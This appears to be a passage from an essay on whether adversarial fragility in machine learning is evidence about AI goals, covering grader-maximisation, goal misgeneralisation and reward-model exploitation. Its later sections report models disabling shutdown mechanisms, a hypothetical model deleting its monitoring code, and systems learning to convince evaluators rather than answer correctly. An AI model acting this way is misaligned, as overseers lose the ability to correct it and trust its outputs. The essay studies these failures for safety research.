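Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks developers can avoid much of this problem by not building agents that try to maximise a grader's score. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks will have adversarial inputs, because there are so many possible plans and the tasks are so hard to define exactly. Simple goals don't seem to help, since nobody knows how to write a grader that would be safe to maximise even for making diamonds or putting a strawberry on a plate. Turner therefore blames the method of maximising a grader's score rather than the complexity of human values.

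Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would rate as hard work. At first he would behave much the same either way. But if he wants high ratings, then as he gets cleverer he will look for flaws in how she gives them. He might notice that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. Eventually he might discover that some strange scribbles on a blackboard would make her rate a plan at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He would have no reason to use the scribbles if he cared about working hard.

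Turner thinks values don't have to be perfect for this to work. On this view, a value is many small influences on a person's decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who loves sweets might stop salivating at the word "candy" and still love sweets. A reflective agent will also try to protect its values. Turner imagines a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away from the house. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid plans that would trick it into believing it had made some, because those plans produce no diamonds. It therefore has no reason to search a billion plans for the one it would rate highest.

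Shah replied that getting the value into the agent can also go wrong. The mother might raise a son who values challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Trainers might accidentally reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks", and later find it filling the universe with clear quartz, even though it wasn't trying to trick anyone. Shah also thought a grader could have errors as long as the agent couldn't exploit them, and that it was unclear which design was safer.

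Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. The programmer and the AI may have different ideas of what counts as a diamond, so the AI may find a way of making diamonds that it considers brilliant and the programmer considers a loophole. Byrnes suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that nobody updates. Turner then clarified that the criticism applies to agents that mainly or only want a high score, not to people who consider five outings and choose the one that sounds most fun.

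Turner is right that an agent that wants diamonds has no general reason to attack its own idea of a diamond. But Shah and Byrnes are right that its idea may be wrong, and that protecting its values would then preserve the mistake. Turner expects that values can be quite imperfect and still work, since there is no exactly correct way to love one's mother. Neither side had experiments showing how large an error could be without causing harm.

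Human behavior is mixed evidence for Turner's view. People who value honesty don't usually look for lies that feel honest, but people on a diet do persuade themselves that a muesli bar doesn't count. An agent with several desires may look for loopholes in one to satisfy another.

Turner's argument also concerns the agent's own search, and is much less reassuring when somebody else is looking for the errors. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that training an AI to have good values is not like computer security, because there is usually no intelligent opponent hunting for flaws. That may be true during training, but people attack chatbots as soon as companies release them. *The AI Alignment Paradox* raises the possibility that the more clearly a model distinguishes good from bad, the easier it is to make it swap the two. Dai worried that people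 would use AI systems to attack other people's values. Someone who is sure of their values can tell their AI to block every message that might change them, but this defence doesn't suit people who still hope to learn from others.

The research organisation FAR AI is less worried about the main AI system in such cases. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it says that a system with good goals is not necessarily dangerous even if others can exploit it, especially if it can improve itself and fix the weakness. But the system can only fix the weakness if it recognises it as a fault, and a system whose sense of good and bad has gone wrong might not.

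## What a robustness record says about an AI's motivations

People who cite the robustness record as a warning about AI goals may be drawing any of four conclusions from it:

- A system that attackers can fool has bad goals.
- Training has given machines a flawed copy of human vision, so it will probably give them a flawed copy of human goals.
- Researchers have patched classifiers for a decade without curing the weakness, so patching may not cure misbehaviour either.
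- The programs that developers use to train and check AI systems are easy to fool, so an AI system can learn to exploit them.

Illusions and perturbations fool humans too, which is a good reply to the claim that a fooled system must have bad goals, though few serious writers make that claim. It is a partial reply to the claim about flawed copies, has little bearing on patching, and makes the problem of exploitable checks worse. Fort's 2024 essay relies on the arguments about flawed copies and failed patches, while Gleave's group at FAR AI worries mainly about the programs that do the checking.

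### Losing at Go

A single person who keeps sound goals during an illusion refutes the rule that fooled systems have bad goals. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is an example among machines. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how FAR AI's researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won 97% of its games. A Go player on the team adapted its strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, could often beat Leela Zero, another top Go program.

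KataGo lost because it misjudged certain positions. Its training rewarded only winning, and nobody concludes that it was trying to lose. More thinking time didn't reliably prevent these losses. An early version of the attack failed once KataGo examined 32 positions before each move, but a later version won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million.

The example is clear partly because winning at Go, unlike kindness, has an exact definition. KataGo's developers therefore never had to convey a goal that they couldn't write down.

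### What it is worth to find that a system is fragile

A more careful claim is that fragility raises the probability that a system has bad goals. How much depends on how common fragility is among misaligned systems compared with aligned ones. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is misaligned. Suppose also that attackers can fool 95% of aligned systems and 98% of misaligned ones. After an attack succeeds, the chance that the system is misaligned is

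(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31

Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are misaligned, and 294 of those are fragile. Of the 700 aligned systems, 665 are fragile. So about 31% of the 959 fragile systems are misaligned, which is hardly more than the original 30%. Only 41 systems withstand attack, and 6 of them are misaligned. Finding that a system is robust would therefore be far more informative than finding that it is fragile, because it would lower the probability of misalignment to about 15%.

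The evidence from people is relevant only to the 95% figure. It suggests that an agent with sound goals can easily be fragile, but it doesn't show how often misaligned systems are fragile. The table shows what happens when either rate changes.

| Aligned systems that are fragile | Misaligned systems that are fragile | Suspicion after finding fragility | Suspicion after finding robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
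| 95% | 98% | 31% | 15% |
| 95% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| 95% | 80% | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 98% | 46% | 2% |

If 95% of aligned systems are fragile, finding that a system is fragile can't raise the suspicion that it is misaligned above 31%, however common fragility is among misaligned systems. So evidence about aligned systems alone is enough to answer the claim that fragility is a sign of misalignment. But how robustness should change the suspicion depends almost entirely on how often misaligned systems are fragile, which is unknown. If they were fragile somewhat less often than aligned ones, finding that a system is robust would raise the suspicion.

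People are weaker evidence for the 95% figure than they seem. They all have much the same visual system, so billions of people are closer to one example than to billions of separate ones. "Fragile" also has to mean the same thing for people and machines. The 2018 perturbations made people only slightly less accurate but fooled the networks on most of the pictures. If "fragile" means that a slight change makes a viewer misname an animal in plain sight, people with time to look are mostly robust, and are therefore an example of sound goals with robust perception. The altered animals in Gaziv's experiment might count against this, unless the changes had turned them into pictures of other animals.

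Evidence from machines better supports the high figure. FAR AI wrote in 2023 that, as far as its researchers knew, no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. That includes classifiers, which have essentially no goals. If every system fails under such attacks, failure can't show which ones are misaligned.

### How people differ from trained networks

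Fort's argument about flawed copies concerns the reliability of teaching by example. If developers teach values the way they taught vision, they should expect similarly flawed copies. The argument doesn't require that a fooled system wants anything bad.

The human case weakens this argument. People also learn to see largely from experience, and what they learn leaves them open to illusions, yet most still acquire values good enough for living with others. A flaw in one learned ability therefore doesn't guarantee a serious flaw in another. But three differences between people and AI systems make the comparison less comforting.

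When people make mistakes, we know from other evidence what they were trying to do. If the carpenter misjudges a length, an observer already knows that she wants equal rails, because she has said so, she has made hundreds of them, and anyone in her place would want the same. A new AI system's goals are still in doubt, so when it makes a mistake, "fooled but well-meaning" is only one possible explanation.

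Nobody trained people to match a specification. When developers ask whether an AI system has the right goals, human goals are the standard, so people can't miss it in the way a machine can. Natural selection is the closest thing people have had to an outside trainer, and it is a discouraging example. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

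Pope thinks this comparison misleads, because natural selection shaped only the brain's learning process and its rewards, while training adjusts a network's values directly. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness, so selection could not have made them want it. Language models, by contrast, learn early in training what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". They could understand these concepts without caring about them, but training can only make a model care about a concept it already has.

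The last difference is that a single network may hold both perception and goals. In a network that turns pixels into actions, the same training adjusts every weight, and there may be no separate part that contains the goal.

### Strange but reliable enough

Carlsmith's essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will acquire a complicated set of inhuman motives, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the motives will be strange, but doubts that strangeness alone would lead to catastrophe. Image classifiers are also strange, since perturbations that people would ignore can cause them to misclassify images. Yet they recognise cats well enough for practical use, even in photographs unlike those they were trained on. An AI system's motives might be reliable in the same imperfect way.

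Carlsmith imagines two AI systems, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty". The two concepts lead to the same behaviour throughout training and testing but differ in some other cases. The second system is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and does something terrible because of the difference. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly, even if two people, Bob and Sally, agree about all everyday cases. Someone who trusts Sally in an unusual case has some reason to doubt Bob because his concept is slightly different, but that difference is not a reason to expect him to lie.

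A flawed concept also does less harm in some roles than in others. Recognising unfamiliar pictures of cats takes a less exact concept of a cat than making the most cat-like picture possible. Carlsmith wants AI systems to use concepts such as honesty mainly as filters that reject any option involving lying or seizing power, rather than as quantities to maximise over the whole future. For a similar reason, Turner objects to agents that maximise a grader's score.

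Carlsmith concedes that strange motives are harder to predict, and that an AI system that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than a cat classifier. He also concedes that a capable AI system might behave well in tests in order to deceive the people testing it, which nobody worries about with a classifier. Finally, a system that pursues an ambitious goal under a rule against lying may look for a way to get what it wants without technically lying, and this search would lead it toward the cases where its concept of lying is weakest.

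The reply works best when nobody is choosing the inputs. Carlsmith's standard is that a system behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Fort points out that an attacker chooses those inputs and will deliberately pick the rare ones that cause failures. A classifier good enough to sort holiday photographs may be useless for checking the identity of someone who wants to get past it.

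Carlsmith also objects that some people treat each case of bad behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many cases of good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. The robustness record has the same bias, because it is a history of attacks, and researchers rarely write papers about the photographs a classifier got right.

### Robust classifiers that disagree with people

In the calculation, finding that a system was robust halved the suspicion. The experiment in which Reznik and colleagues tested robustified networks against each other is a reason to expect a smaller reduction.

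Each network predicted people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, although people largely agreed with one another. The networks were still at chance on the pictures where all ten viewers agreed.

A network with human-like categories could have done well even on pictures designed to divide two networks. To check that such pictures don't force each network to be wrong half the time, the researchers simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement among them. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices, even on pictures aimed at it.

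Reznik and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of adversarial training, which keeps a network's answers steady for images close to ordinary photographs but gives no direct guidance about where one category should end and another begin further away. Among 17 other robustified networks, those with better robustness scores did not match people more closely.

A network can have robust perception and still have categories that don't match people's. This is the reverse of the human case, in which fragile perception can accompany sound goals. The finding is about categories such as frogs and garbage trucks, not goals. People's categories may also have undiscovered oddities, since nobody can yet tailor a picture to one person's brain the way they can to a network. But if an AI system's goals depend on categories it has learned, passing a robustness test would be weak evidence that those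 goals are the intended ones.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers have produced a flawed goal directly, so there is no need to infer one from flawed vision. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. In each training level, the agent started at the left, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. It learned to do this well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

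Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in unfamiliar conditions. In a failure of capability, the agent dies or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralisation, it skilfully pursues the wrong goal, which can be more dangerous. They note the two are hard to tell apart in a system that only labels pictures, and give adversarial examples as a case where researchers disagree.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could walk through. The agent's network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. But the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. Neither component had learned to value the coin, and each had learned a different wrong goal.

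Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. This record is much better than the one for perturbations, but the researchers knew which two goals the training had failed to separate. Developers who don't suspect an ambiguity won't add the examples that resolve it.

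Later work made the agent's failure look less like a simple case of wanting the wrong thing:

- *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline, so it did little better than collecting coins by accident. A modified agent reached 65.42%.
- Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the agent ask a supervisor for help. This improved its performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after something had gone wrong. Their analysis suggested that the internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

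If that is right, there may be no answer to whether the agent misperceives the coin or doesn't want it. Telling an agent the truth can help us distinguish mistakes from bad aims, but this agent cannot store the information that the coin is behind it.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such goals more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. Next, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Although the agents had never had to choose between objects during training, the researchers could predict their choices by giving each object a single score for how much an agent favoured it. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the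 pairs held back for testing.

The agents' preferences also reflected their history. Features of the first object kept some of their value to the agents after the second round, even when the second object lacked them. The agents were small networks in toy mazes, and their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of large language models. Still, because the experiments measured what the agents pursued, they are better evidence that training can produce unintended goals than any number of misclassified adversarial images.

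### Ten years of patches

Fort describes adversarial training as correcting mistakes one at a time, and thinks there are far too many possible mistakes for this to work in realistic settings. Fort sees the same pattern in chatbots, whose safeguards users routinely get around. In 2024, Carlini told a workshop of AI safety researchers that his own field had got nowhere in ten years, and that they had a harder problem and less time.

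Human susceptibility to adversarial perturbations doesn't answer this argument, which is about whether a way of fixing machines works. An engineer can't infer from a person's good intentions whether the next patch to a machine will hold.

A better reply is Pope's point that training has no adversary looking for flaws. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, but a training method that produces good values 99% of the time doesn't get worse with use. This is a good reason not to apply the robustness record directly to the training of values, though Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary.

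Some long contests between attackers and defenders end. FAR AI gives the example of encryption, where codebreakers defeated one method after another for centuries. The American standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its replacement, adopted in 2001, had withstood two decades of scrutiny when FAR AI wrote. FAR AI's researchers gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that adversarial robustness is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved.

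Fixes can also hide a problem. Some adversarially trained networks learned to resist the usual attacks without becoming much more robust, and they still failed on perturbations that researchers had built against other networks. Training a model to stop misbehaving could go wrong in the same way if the model learns to avoid only the misbehaviour that its developers can detect.

### Fooling the overseer

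People can't judge every answer a model gives during training. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the main system to get high ratings from it. The reward model is a network with its own weaknesses, and when it overrates an answer, training strengthens whatever produced that answer. This happens even if the main system has no bad motive, because the training process is itself a search for high ratings.

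FAR AI notes that reward models for language still give high ratings to some gibberish. To limit this, developers penalise the main system for moving too far from the text it produced before. FAR AI rates the risk of exploitation as high both for training on a reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge answers that are too difficult for them. It rates the risk as low to medium when a system learns to imitate examples, since the system gains nothing by fooling a judge. The risk is also low to medium for tools that only inspect a finished system, but it rises if developers keep adjusting and retesting the system until it passes.

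Human susceptibility makes this problem worse, because people also oversee AI systems. In one case, people were training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to look as if it was grasping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

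A human bias that is harmless to a viewer could matter when people's judgments are used to train an AI. In the experiments with omelettes and cats, the smallest perturbations moved people's choices from 50% to 52%, a shift no single viewer would notice. Over 100,000 comparisons, a bias of that size would be distinguishable from chance, and a system trained on those comparisons could learn it. Nobody has shown that training exploits this particular bias.

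A fragile overseer can give the main system bad goals. If convincing answers earn more reward than correct ones, the system may learn to aim at convincing people. Attacking the finished system wouldn't reveal this fragility, because it is in the overseer. FAR AI's researchers most want alignment methods that still work when the programs doing the checking are easy to fool.

### Evidence closer to motives

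Researchers who want to know what an AI system is trying to do can investigate particular acts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical case in which a company catches its model deleting code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter. *Model Incrimination* describes six test environments in which models do worrying things, so that researchers can practise identifying the cause. The paper's method starts with a list of possible explanations.

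Changing a model's instructions can help distinguish between explanations for its behaviour. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting, which would be surprising if it were determined to survive.

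That explanation may not fit every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Clearer instructions affected their behaviour, but the models differed greatly. They were also less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers set a model's general rules. A model could also comply only because it suspected a test.

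Repeating a task helps to show whether an error has a steady cause. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides errors with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model that deletes the monitoring code in every run shows mostly bias, while one that deletes something different each time shows mostly variance, and its failure looks more like an industrial accident. The paper treats bias as the mark of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, but a consistent error can also come from perception. People who look at the Müller-Lyer lines misjudge their lengths in the same way every time because of how they see the lines, not because of what they want.

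The robustness record also mixes cases in which a model carried out a user's harmful request with cases in which it acted on motivations of its own. A chatbot that gives in to a clever prompt may only be doing what a user asked. Anthropic (2026) separated the two kinds of case in simulations with at least 14 models from six companies.

No amount of good behaviour in training can establish which goal an AI has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using labels supplied by an engineer. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. If the engineer's labels are always right, an agent with either goal would get full marks on every training example. The two goals lead to different answers only on code that would fool the engineer.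 Researchers can therefore test which goal the agent has by hiding a fault in a program, so that it looks sound to people, and seeing whether the agent reports it.
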